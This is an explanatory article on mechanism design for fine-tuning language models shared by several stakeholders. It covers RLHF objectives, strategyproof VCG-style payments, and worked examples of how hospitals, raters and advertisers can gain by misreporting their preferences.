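# Mechanism design for fine-tuning and serving models with multiple stakeholders

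## The setting and the terms of mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead people with private knowledge and conflicting aims to a good joint outcome. In AI, it applies to models that several parties share. For example, a group of hospitals in one city, each with its own speciality, may want a language model suited to their work. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose, costs too much for each to do alone, so they pay a provider to fine-tune one model for all of them. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of case to motivate its analysis. The hospitals share core values but differ in focus, and they split the bill, not necessarily equally. The provider has to ask each hospital what it wants but cannot check the reply, so a heart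 centre that wants somewhat more cardiology in the model's answers may do best by claiming to care only about cardiology.

Advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's answer pose a related problem on very different terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, of 21 October 2026, reports that over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns in ChatGPT and that ads are available in 89 countries. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a system that interprets the conversation, runs auctions and serves sponsored placements. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and proposes a mechanism for advertisers whose interests compete within the generated content itself. The person who reads the answer places no bid in this competition. Unlike the hospitals,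 which report once before training and then all use the same model, advertisers compete afresh over each answer, and one firm's gain is often another's loss.

### From preferences to a trained model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed prompt, a model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers, and fine-tuning moves probability from some answers to others.

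Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to do this from people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model by sampling answers and scoring each with the reward model. Leading models now also go through several other training stages, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

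A reward model is a function that scores an answer by how much a participant likes it. Developers usually fit it to comparisons, on the assumption that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

A gap of 1 means that the person picks A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these percentages, so the scores have no natural zero. The gap measures how consistently someone chooses, which may not match how much the choice matters to them. A designer has to put participants' scores on a common scale before adding them up. Sun and colleagues stipulate that each participant's scores are non-negative and either sum to 1 over all answers or have a maximum of 1.

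With the scores on one scale, write $R(y)=\sum_i w_i r_i(y)$ for the total reward of answer $y$, where $w_i$ is the weight of participant $i$, for instance the number of people in a group. The provider looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises expected total reward minus a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with which training begins:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

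The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty exists because a reward model only approximates what people want. A language model trained to maximize the reward without the penalty ends up giving answers that score well but aren't what people want.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-R/\beta$. Now multiply each reference probability by $\exp(R(y)/\beta)$ and divide by the sum of all these products, $Z$, so that the results form a proper distribution. The quantity to minimise then becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this new distribution, minus $\log Z$, on which the choice of $\pi$ has no effect. A KL divergence is never negative and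 reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. Hence

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a prompt about a child's heart medicine has two possible answers: A, a full table of drug interactions, and B, a plain explanation for parents. The reference model gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The heart centre scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and a children's hospital scores them 0.3 and 0.7, so with equal weights the totals are 1.2 and 0.8. With $\beta=0.5$ the products are $0.4\times e^{2.4}\approx 4.41$ and $0.6\times e^{1.6}\approx 2.97$, so the fine-tuned model gives A about 60% of the time. The objective is then about 1.00, compared with 0.96 for the unchanged reference model. Always answering A would give only 0.74, because the penalty exceeds the extra reward.

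Weakening the penalty shifts probability toward answer A, which gets 42% at $\beta=5$, hardly more than before training, and 97% at $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the answer with the higher total approaches 100%, and a small change in one participant's report can then flip the outcome. This matters in practice because *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training work omits the KL penalty altogether. Real training only approximates $\pi^*$, since $Z$ sums over every possible answer and nobody can enumerate them all.

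### What counts as a good mechanism

A mechanism is an aggregation rule, with or without a payment rule, that the provider announces before participants report. Given all the reports, the aggregation rule produces one model or one answer, and the payment rule sets what each participant pays. In the version that Sun and colleagues study, each group reports a reward model and its size, and the provider returns a fine-tuned model and bills each group once.

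To say whether honesty pays, one needs a measure of gain. The usual assumption is quasi-linear utility: a participant's gain is the value of the outcome minus the money paid,

$$u_i = w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i(y)]-p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the payment and the value is the expected reward under the final model, counted once for each member of the group. The assumption does more work than it seems to. It puts rewards and money in the same unit, and it makes a thousand dollars weigh the same for a rich hospital and a poor one.

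A mechanism is strategyproof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if honest reporting is at least as good for each participant as any misreport, whatever the others report. This property is valuable because a hospital doesn't need to predict what the others will do. A weaker, Bayesian version requires only that honest reporting be at least as good on average, given the participant's beliefs about the others. Without payments, the rule in the two-answer example is not strategyproof. Under honest reports, the heart centre's value is 0.58. If it reports scores of 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of answer A rises to 69% and the centre's value, by its true scores, rises to 0.65.

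Individual rationality means that an honest participant is never worse off for taking part. Formally, $u_i\ge 0$ under honest reporting, where zero is the utility of staying out. Zero may not be the right benchmark if a participant has good alternatives. For example, a hospital that could stay out and still use the shared model, or tune a cheaper one of its own, may decline an offer that satisfies the formal condition.

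The revelation principle, as stated in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), applies to any mechanism in which every participant has a best strategy whatever the others do. A mechanism that asks participants for their preferences directly and plays those strategies on their behalf reaches the same outcome, and honesty is a best strategy in it. Schemes with several rounds or coded messages therefore cannot reach any strategyproof outcome that direct reports cannot, which is why the literature concentrates on direct reports.

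### The second-price auction and the VCG payment

Payments can make honesty profitable, and the simplest case is the sale of one item. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If three advertisers value a slot at 10, 7 and 4 and all bid honestly, the first wins and pays 7, for a gain of 3. The first advertiser would pay the same price after bidding 12 or 8, and would lose the slot and the gain by bidding 6. The second could win by bidding 11, but would then pay 10 for a slot they value at 7, a loss of 3. Bidding above or below one's true value never helps, because a bid affects only whether the bidder wins, and the price is set by the other bids.

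Participants may not see this, however. Novikov reports Li's distinction between an open ascending auction, where the right behaviour is obvious at every moment, and a sealed second-price auction, where it takes an argument to work out. The auctioneer can also slip in an invented bid of 9.9 without the winner noticing. Akbarpour and Li showed that an optimal auction cannot be at once sealed and one-shot, strategyproof, and proof against undetectable cheating by the auctioneer.

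Vickrey, Clarke and Groves extended the idea between 1961 and 1973 from a single item to any joint decision. The mechanism picks the outcome $x^*$ with the highest social welfare, the sum of participants' values. It then charges each participant the loss that their presence causes the others:

$$p_i=\max_x\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(x)-\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(x^*)$$

The first term is the highest total value the others could get without participant $i$, and the second is the total value they get with $i$ present. In the single-item auction, the difference is the second-highest value for the winner and zero for everyone else.

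Suppose three hospitals must choose between two finished versions of a model and report these values, in thousands of dollars:

| Hospital | Value of version A | Value of version B | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart centre | 60 | 20 | 25 |
| Children's hospital | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Rehabilitation clinic | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 25 |

Version A wins. Without the heart centre, the other two would have chosen B, which is worth 65 to them. A is worth only 40 to them, so the heart centre pays the difference, 25. Removing either of the others leaves A in place, so they pay nothing.

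If the children's hospital exaggerates and reports 60 for version B, B wins by 105 to 100, and the hospital gets a version worth 40 to it. But its report reduces the others' total value from 90 under A to 45 under B, so it pays 45 and loses 5 overall, whereas an honest report would have gained it 10. In general, a participant's value minus the VCG payment equals the sum of its true value and the others' reported values for the chosen outcome, minus an amount it cannot affect. Each participant therefore wants that sum to be as large as possible, and the mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises it when the participant reports honestly.

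VCG payments are based on each participant's influence on the outcome, though, so they need not match the cost of training. If training cost 85, the payments in the table would fall 60 short. A flat fee of 20 for each hospital would cover the shortfall and keep truthful reporting optimal, because the fee does not depend on anyone's report. But it would also leave the children's hospital 10 worse off than if it had not taken part, which violates individual rationality. The standard VCG formula also does not fit fine-tuning, where the objective includes the KL penalty as well as the participants' values. An extended VCG payment accounts for both.

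### What a designer has to settle

The designer must first decide what participants report. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists comparisons, rankings, numerical scores, corrections and free text among the kinds of feedback used. The groups in the hospital model report an entire reward model and a headcount, while participants in token auctions submit a bid and their own language model. A richer report gives the provider more information but also gives participants more room to misreport. How the provider asks for feedback also affects who answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that data labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, or may be there because of a platform's contract terms, so mechanism design is relevant even before a reward model exists.

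The next decision is whether the rule acts at training or at serving, when the model answers a query. A rule at training changes the model, so everyone gets the same result and a mistake lasts until the next training run. The provider must also, in principle, train again to find out what the others would have had without one participant. A rule at serving adjusts a single answer without changing the model. It can take into account which participants care about that query, but it has to finish while the user waits, and it gives participants thousands of chances to learn how it reacts to them.

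Payments make VCG possible, and without them impossibility theorems sharply limit what a strategyproof rule can do. But while hospitals may agree to pay, citizens or volunteer raters would not, and quasi-linear utility describes participants poorly when their means differ widely. Novikov cites work showing that when money is worth more to some participants than to others, the best mechanism may ration access or use other non-price instruments.

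The last decision concerns people who do not take part, such as the hospitals' patients or the chatbot's user. The formulas define social welfare as the sum of the participants' values only, so a strategyproof mechanism can serve every bidder faithfully and still leave the user worse off. The KL penalty gives outsiders some indirect protection by keeping the output close to the reference model's, but only to the extent that the reference model served them well. A designer can also add a term for the user's interest to the objective, one that no participant's report can change. Honest reporting remains a best strategy if the payments also account for this term. However, the provider has to write the term, and in the advertising case the provider also collects the payments.

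## How participants gain by misreporting their preferences

### Measuring the gain

A provider can test an aggregation rule before deployment by playing a dishonest participant. It picks true preferences for everyone and runs the rule on honest reports. Then it changes one participant's report, keeps the others fixed, runs the rule again, and scores both outcomes by that participant's true preferences. Regret is the largest gain that any misreport achieves:

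$$\text{regret}_i=\max_{\hat r_i}\,u_i(\hat r_i, r_{-i})-u_i(r_i, r_{-i})$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the misreport and $r_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's reports. A strategyproof rule has zero regret for every participant under every combination of preferences. In the earlier heart medicine example, the heart centre's regret is about 0.07, because scores of 1 and 0 are the most extreme report the scale allows.

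A single profitable misreport shows that a rule can be gamed, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it can't be. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe this problem in auctions that neural networks learn from data. Designers usually look for misreports by improving a trial report in small steps. This search can stop far short of the best misreport, so a mechanism may look strategyproof in training but fail against a stronger search. Longer searches from many starting points help, but they still cover only the kinds of misreport that the tester thought to include, so testers benefit from knowing which kinds work.

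The simplest way to gain is to exaggerate when reports are averaged. In an example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), one rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. An honest report of 3 produces an average of 5. A report of 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to what the rater wants. The median would be 6 in both cases. LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark that averaged banks' submissions, created the same incentive. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2018) credit Galton with noticing in 1907 that averaging rewards extreme proposals.

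### Two raters and two answers

Most reward models learn from comparisons rather than scores, which makes a misreport less visible. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes each answer by a list of features and each rater by a weight on every feature. A rater's reward for an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). The learner has enough data to recover the weights behind each rater's comparisons, and it picks the answer with the higher total reward across both raters.

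| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, honest | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total with honest reports | 1 | 3/4 |
| Rater 1, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with the misreport | 1/2 | 3/4 |

With honest reports, answer a wins and rater 1 gets 1/2. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature and reports (1, −1), answer b wins. Rater 1's true value rises to 3/4, and rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0. Any reported weight below −1/2 on the second feature would have worked. If rater 2 retaliates with (−1, 1), both answers total 0 and the learner has no basis for choosing between them.

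Raters answer comparisons rather than submit weights, so rater 1 misreports by answering as someone with weights (1, −1) would. Under the comparison formula given earlier, rater 1 then chooses b over a about 68% of the time instead of 56%. A provider who saw only those choices would have little reason to suspect misreporting.

The manipulation works because these percentages reflect how strong a preference is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines the case where raters instead always choose the answer they like better. They can then misstate the direction of a preference but not its strength, and RLHF converges to a strategyproof rule of issue-by-issue voting. RLHF stays close to this rule if raters are decisive on every query the deployed model receives. Raters therefore have the most room to manipulate the outcome on queries where they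 would waver if honest.

Raters can also gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the least satisfied rater. To show this, Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the same answers and the same rater 1 but give rater 2 weights (1/2, 1/2). If both raters report honestly, the learner chooses answer a, which gives each of them 1/2, because b would give rater 2 only 3/8. If rater 1 instead reports (1, −1), a appears to give rater 1 nothing. The lowest reported reward is then 0 under a and 3/8 under b, so the learner chooses b. By appearing worst-off under a, rater 1 again gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. The proof compares only always giving a with always giving b. After the same misreport, a learner that could randomise between them would give b with probability 4/7, and rater 1 would still get about 0.64 on average.

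Many providers pool all comparisons into one reward model without tracking who made them. As Kleine Buening and colleagues recount, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that standard RLHF then implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Raters also have a reason to misreport under this rule, because they can lower the score of their favourite answer's closest rival by marking it below answers they like less.

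### How one rater can ruin the result

Pessimistic Social Welfare is a method that maximises total reward under cautious estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make its result almost arbitrarily bad, no matter how many raters there are.

In a numerical example of their construction, eleven raters judge answers on three features. Ten of the raters each put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature, and rater 1 puts a weight of 1 on the second. Nobody cares about the third, which could be the number of tables in an answer. Answer a has about 1 unit of the first feature and none of the others. Answer b has 0.01 units of the second and about 1 unit of the third. Summed over all raters, the true value is about 1 for a and 0.01 for b.

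Rater 1 now claims to care only about tables, with a weight of 1. Because b has very slightly more of the third feature than a has of the first, b wins. Total welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01, and rater 1 gains only 0.01. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number brings the share of welfare lost arbitrarily close to 100%.

Rater 1 could not have done this by exaggerating a real preference, because answer b contains so little of the second feature that even the largest permitted weight adds only 0.01 to its score. But answer b contains plenty of the third feature, and the honest raters give that feature no weight, so their reports don't offset Rater 1's claim to value it. A tester should therefore include misreports about features that seem irrelevant to everyone.

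The example also depends on the ten honest raters having weak preferences. Their weights add up to 1, the most that rater 1 may claim alone. If the provider first rescaled everyone's rewards to the same range, *a* would win by about ten to one.

### Why a common scale is not enough

Sun and colleagues put all participants on a common scale and find that they can still gain by misreporting. Their results cover the training objective described earlier, with the KL penalty or a similar one and without payments. They assume that the trained model gives every answer a positive probability, and they leave aside the simpler strategy of overstating group size.

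Theorem 4.2 covers two cases. If a group gives every answer the same score, honesty is optimal, but only because the group doesn't care what the model does. If a group gives at least two different scores and its lowest score is above zero, some misreport is strictly better than honesty whatever the other groups report, so the group can gain without knowing or guessing anything about them.

A group can gain by understating how much it likes its least-liked answer. If the scale fixes the highest score at 1, lowering that answer's score makes the trained model produce it less often and every other answer more often, including those the group likes more. If the scores must instead sum to 1, the group moves some of the score from its least-liked answer to its favourite. Sun and colleagues tested this second misreport in 100,000 random games with five groups and ten answers, and it raised the misreporting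 group's value on average at every size of shift they tried.

The trick fails when the least-liked answer already has a score of zero. Theorem 4.3 deals with this case for penalties that are smooth and strongly convex. It uses a function $t(z)$ that estimates how the group's true value responds to a change in the reported score of answer $z$. For the KL penalty, their general formula reduces to

$$t(z)=\frac{r_i(z)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i(y)]}{\beta}$$

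where $\pi$ is the model that honest reports would produce. The numerator is the answer's score minus the group's average score under that model. A group gains by overstating answers that are better than this average and understating those that are worse. With the highest score fixed at 1, honesty is suboptimal as soon as one answer has a true score strictly between 0 and 1 that differs from the average. With scores that sum to 1, a below-average answer of this kind is enough. Overstating an above-average one requires a further condition, because the extra points have to come from another answer.

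For example, suppose a group scores three answers 1, 0.6 and 0, the reference model gives each the same probability, $\beta$ is 0.5, and all other participants are indifferent. Honest reporting gives the group an average score of 0.80. Because the middle answer scores below that average, the group can raise its true average to 0.85 by reporting that answer as 0. The other participants are indifferent, so the misreport only counteracts the KL penalty. Groups whose true scores are all 0 or 1 cannot exaggerate their scores any further, but Sun and colleagues argue that the conditions for profitable misreporting are very likely to hold.

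### Misreports tried on a language model

Sun and colleagues also tested two misreports on Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023. It is far behind current models, but this matters little because the incentive to misreport comes from the aggregation rule. In one game, one group sharing the model wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In another, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted good ones. To avoid training a new model for every report, the researchers trained one model per reward model, blended these into a finite set, and used the rule to choose from the set.

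One misreport inflated the group's size. The other mixed the rival's reward model into the group's own with a negative sign, for instance by reporting twice its own scores minus the rival's. Both raised the misreporting group's value before payments, in both games and for all three splits of group sizes. Further simulations with three groups, which valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, show how large the gains can be:

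| True group sizes | Report by the first group | Its value before payment | Total for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Honest | 2.66 | 3.08 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Size × 1.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Honest | 1.05 | 6.94 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size × 1.5 | 1.05 | 6.94 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size × 2 | 3.54 | 4.68 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size × 3 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3, 1, 4 | Honest | 0.79 | 5.37 |
| 3, 1, 4 | Twice its own scores minus the others' | 2.66 | 3.54 |

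In the game with groups of sizes 4, 5 and 3, overstating size by half changes nothing, but doubling the reported size more than triples the misreporting group's value. Tripling it leaves the other two groups with nothing. Testing only small exaggerations would not have revealed these gains. The extended VCG payment removes the gains from misreporting in all these games.

The two misreports call for different defences. A group can inflate its headcount without knowing anything about the other groups, but a provider can often check the figure against staff lists or contracts. A group that subtracts a rival's scores needs a fair idea of what the rival wants, but the provider has no record against which to check a stated preference.

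### Whether people misreport in practice

These results show that misreporting pays, but not that people do it. The closest experimental evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. *The consequences of AI training on human decision making* reports five experiments in which people who knew their choices would train an AI proposer changed their behaviour to teach it fairness, whether or not they could benefit from the training. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts of $1 to $6. Participants gave up money to push for fair splits, and the change persisted after they learned that their choices no longer trained anything.

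So people adjust their feedback when they know that a model will learn from it. But these participants paid to make the model fairer, while the theorems concern people who distort their reports for their own gain. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) ask whether such changes are intuitive and driven by social norms, or deliberate attempts to gain. This matters to a designer because a payment rule that makes honesty profitable would do little to change feedback that comes from habit or a social norm.

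Voting experiments show self-interested exaggeration more clearly. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, studied rules that discard the most extreme reports and average the rest. Voters still exaggerated their positions at all but the most extreme levels of trimming. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, found in a large online survey that people choose content partly to influence what a recommender system will show them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*.

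When everyone exaggerates, the majority can gain at the minority's expense. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses a rule that averages the preferences of a majority and a minority group. Even when everyone reports honestly, the minority gets less than its proportional share of influence. When people report strategically, the majority gets its way entirely whenever there is an equilibrium (a set of reports where nobody can gain by changing only their own).

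None of these studies had raters compare a language model's answers, a task in which honest error makes strategic misreporting hard to detect. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, and that reward models learned the resulting errors without any visible change in standard metrics. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter would not remove a careful strategic rater, whose false answers are consistent with one another.

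The incentive to misreport also varies with influence. A paid rater among thousands can barely change the model and may not care how it behaves, while a hospital whose reports carry a third of the weight has both the means and a reason to misreport. If the hospital reports only once, the provider has no earlier reports to compare. Repeated rounds would allow comparison, but they would also let the hospital learn how the rule responds to its reports.

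## Charging groups for their influence on a fine-tuned model

A provider that cannot check what a hospital wants can make exaggeration unprofitable by charging for its effects. Sun and colleagues propose billing each group according to how much its reported preferences change the shared model. Misreporting may get the group a model it prefers, but it raises the bill by at least as much as the improvement is worth to the group.

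### What groups report and what they pay

As before, each group reports a reward model and its number of members, which must be a whole number up to a publicly known maximum. The provider then trains one model, $\pi^*$, that maximises the weighted total reward minus a penalty $D(\pi)$ for moving away from the reference model.

The mechanism works with any f-divergence as the penalty, not just KL. An f-divergence takes the ratio of new to old probability for each answer, applies a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and averages the results over the reference model's answers. The KL penalty uses $f(x)=\beta x\log x$. Other common choices are the chi-squared penalty, $\beta(x-1)^2$, and total variation, $\beta|x-1|$.

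To work out group $i$'s bill, the provider also needs $\pi_{-i}$, the model it would have trained for the other groups alone, under the same penalty. Write

$$W_{-i}(\pi)=\sum_{j\ne i}w_j\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_j(y)]-D(\pi)$$

for the training objective without group $i$'s value. The group pays

$$p_i=W_{-i}(\pi_{-i})-W_{-i}(\pi^*)$$

This is the VCG payment from the three-hospital example with the penalty added on both sides. The penalty acts like an extra participant who prefers the reference model, always reports truthfully and never pays. Each group pays for the value the other groups lose because of it and for moving the model further from the reference model. Even a group with no rivals pays the penalty that its own preferences cause. Economists call this an affine maximizer payment because the rule maximises a weighted sum of values plus a term that depends only on the outcome.

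### Why honesty is the best report

Suppose group $i$'s report leads the provider to train some model $\pi$. The group's value minus its payment is

$$u_i=\Big(w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i(y)]+W_{-i}(\pi)\Big)-W_{-i}(\pi_{-i})$$

The rest of the argument is the same as for ordinary VCG payments. Group $i$ cannot affect the last term, and the expression in large brackets is the training objective, calculated with the group's true scores and true size. The provider maximises exactly this expression if the group reports honestly, so no other report can do better. This holds even if other groups misreport, but the objective must be a sum, so the argument does not apply to rules such as MaxMin-RLHF.

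The same algebra shows that honest groups want to take part. Since $\pi^*$ scores at least as high on the full objective as $\pi_{-i}$ does, an honest group's utility satisfies

$$u_i\ \ge\ w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{-i}}[r_i(y)]\ \ge\ 0$$

The final step holds because scores are never negative. The middle expression is the value to group $i$ of the model that the others would have trained without it. A hospital that stayed out but could still use the shared model for free would get that value, so it has no reason to free-ride. This is a stronger guarantee than individual rationality, although a flat fee to recover training costs could remove it.

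### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each with probability 0.5, and the KL penalty has strength 1. Group 1 has two members and scores A at 1 and B at 0. Group 2 has one member and scores A at 0 and B at 1. Summed over members, the total reward is 2 for A and 1 for B, so the trained model gives A with probability $e^2/(e^2+e)\approx 0.731$, and the KL penalty is 0.111.

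Without group 1, the model would give B with probability 0.731, and group 2's value minus the penalty would be 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620. With group 1 present, the probability of B is 0.269, and group 2's value minus the penalty is 0.269 − 0.111 = 0.158. Group 1 pays the difference, 0.462. Group 1's value is 2 × 0.731 = 1.462, so its net gain is 1.462 − 0.462 = 1.000.

Group 2 pays much less. Without it, the model would give A with probability 0.881, and group 1's value minus the penalty would be 1.434 instead of 1.351. Group 2 pays the difference, 0.083, out of a value of 0.269, so it nets 0.186. If it had stayed out and used the model for free, it would have got only 0.119.

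Group 1 could try claiming a different size:

| Size group 1 claims | Probability of A | True value to group 1 | Payment | Net gain | Net gain if the payment ignored the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.120 | 0.880 | 0.769 |
| 2 (honest) | 0.731 | 1.462 | 0.462 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 1.762 | 0.829 | 0.933 | 1.150 |
| 4 | 0.953 | 1.905 | 1.075 | 0.830 | 1.222 |

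Claiming four members raises group 1's value by 0.443 but its payment by 0.613. The last column shows why the provider has to include the penalty in the payment. If the provider charged only for group 2's lost reward, group 1 would gain by inflating its size, because it would not pay for moving the model away from the reference. The two payments are equal in the honest row only because the models with and without group 1 happen to mirror each other here and so carry equal penalties.

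With a KL penalty, the highest achievable objective is $\beta\log Z$, where $Z$ is the normalising sum from the exact solution. This gives a shortcut for calculating an honest group's net gain, which is $\beta\log(Z/Z_{-i})$. For group 1, $Z\approx5.054$ and $Z_{-1}\approx1.859$, so the ratio is $e$ and the net gain is exactly 1. An engineer can use this formula to check a payment routine on small cases, but nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model.

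### Why this payment is essentially unique

Sun and colleagues prove that a provider has very little freedom to change what it charges groups while still keeping them honest. A training rule has payment equivalence if any two payment rules that make it strategyproof differ, for each group, only by an amount that does not depend on that group's own report. The provider can then add a fee or discount, which may depend on the other groups' reports, but it cannot change how a group's bill depends on that group's own report.

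Suppose the other groups' reports are fixed and a group can submit either of two reports, $s$ and $t$, that lead to slightly different models. If the group's true preferences are $s$, it must not gain by reporting $t$, so the bill for $t$ must exceed the bill for $s$ by at least the extra value the group would get from the model that $t$ produces. If its true preferences are $t$, it must not gain by reporting $s$, so the difference can be no larger than the extra value it would get from that same model. When $s$ and $t$ are close, these two limits are nearly equal. Adding up the differences over many small steps between any two reports therefore determines the difference between their bills.

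If everyone knows the group sizes and groups report only reward models, such a chain always exists, and payment equivalence holds for every training rule that some payment can make strategyproof. Private sizes break the chain because sizes are whole numbers, so a report can't move gradually from one size to another. Sun and colleagues restore the chain with a report that gives every answer the same score. A group that reports this indifference has no effect on the model, whatever size it claims, so the chain can run from the group's real preferences to indifference, change the size there, and continue to any other preferences.

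This repair also requires a continuous training rule, meaning that small changes in the weighted scores produce small changes in the model. Sun and colleagues show that the KL and chi-squared penalties ensure continuity. Under the total variation penalty, the model can change abruptly. With two equally likely answers, the best model stays at 50/50 until the gap in total reward exceeds $2\beta$, then jumps to 100% on the answer with the higher reward. Training without any penalty causes a similar jump. Honesty remains optimal in both cases, but the uniqueness theorem for private sizes covers neither.

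Uniqueness limits what the provider can collect. A provider that never wants to pay groups to take part must charge at least the affine maximizer payment, because an indifferent group already owes nothing under it and any discount would make that group's fee negative. Individual rationality also caps the fee, sometimes at almost nothing. For example, if a one-member group's favourite answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and every other group wants the opposite, the group cannot gain more than 0.001, so a larger fee would leave it worse off than staying out.

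The cap is looser in the worked example. Given group 2's report, the smallest net gain an honest group could have in group 1's place is 0.380, which occurs when the group is a single member who wants only A. The provider could therefore add up to 0.380 to group 1's bill and, by the same reasoning, up to 0.186 to group 2's. Charging both maximums would raise total revenue from about 0.54 to 1.11. Both groups would still report honestly, but group 2 would gain nothing by joining.

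### When the provider misreads the scores

The proof assumes that the provider trains on exactly the scores that groups report. In practice, there are errors, partly because the provider estimates a model's value from sampled answers. Sun and colleagues show that if the score the provider uses for an answer differs from the reported one by at most $\epsilon$, a group can gain at most $2w_i\epsilon$ on average by misreporting its reward model.

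The factor of 2 appears because the provider may undervalue the model that an honest report should produce by up to $w_i\epsilon$ and overvalue the model it trains instead by the same amount. Errors in the other groups' scores do not increase the bound, since honesty is optimal whatever those groups report. For group 1 in the worked example, an error of 0.05 would allow a gain of at most 0.2, a fifth of its honest net gain.

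The bound may be large because $\epsilon$ is the largest error over all possible answers, and a reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers may be far off on strange ones. The theorem also applies only if groups report their size truthfully and training finds the exact optimum for the noisy scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a group will be honest if the effort of finding and building a better report outweighs a gain of $2w_i\epsilon$. That argument is weakest for the largest groups, because the possible gain grows with the number of members while the effort of designing the report need not.

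### The payments in experiments

The Llama-2 experiments described earlier also included payments. In both games, the groups had sizes 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3, and only the first group misreported. Its payment rose as it exaggerated more and offset the gain in value, so honest reporting gave it the highest net gain in every case.

For the simulations with three groups, Sun and colleagues used scores that another paper had reported. The table below adds the payments, which follow from the reported values and net gains. It also adds a game in which the first two groups mixed helpfulness and harmlessness in opposite proportions of 80 to 20:

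| True group sizes | Report by the first group | Value | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Honest | 2.66 | 2.09 | 0.57 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Size × 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Honest | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size × 2 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size × 3 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 |
| 3, 1, 4 | Honest | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
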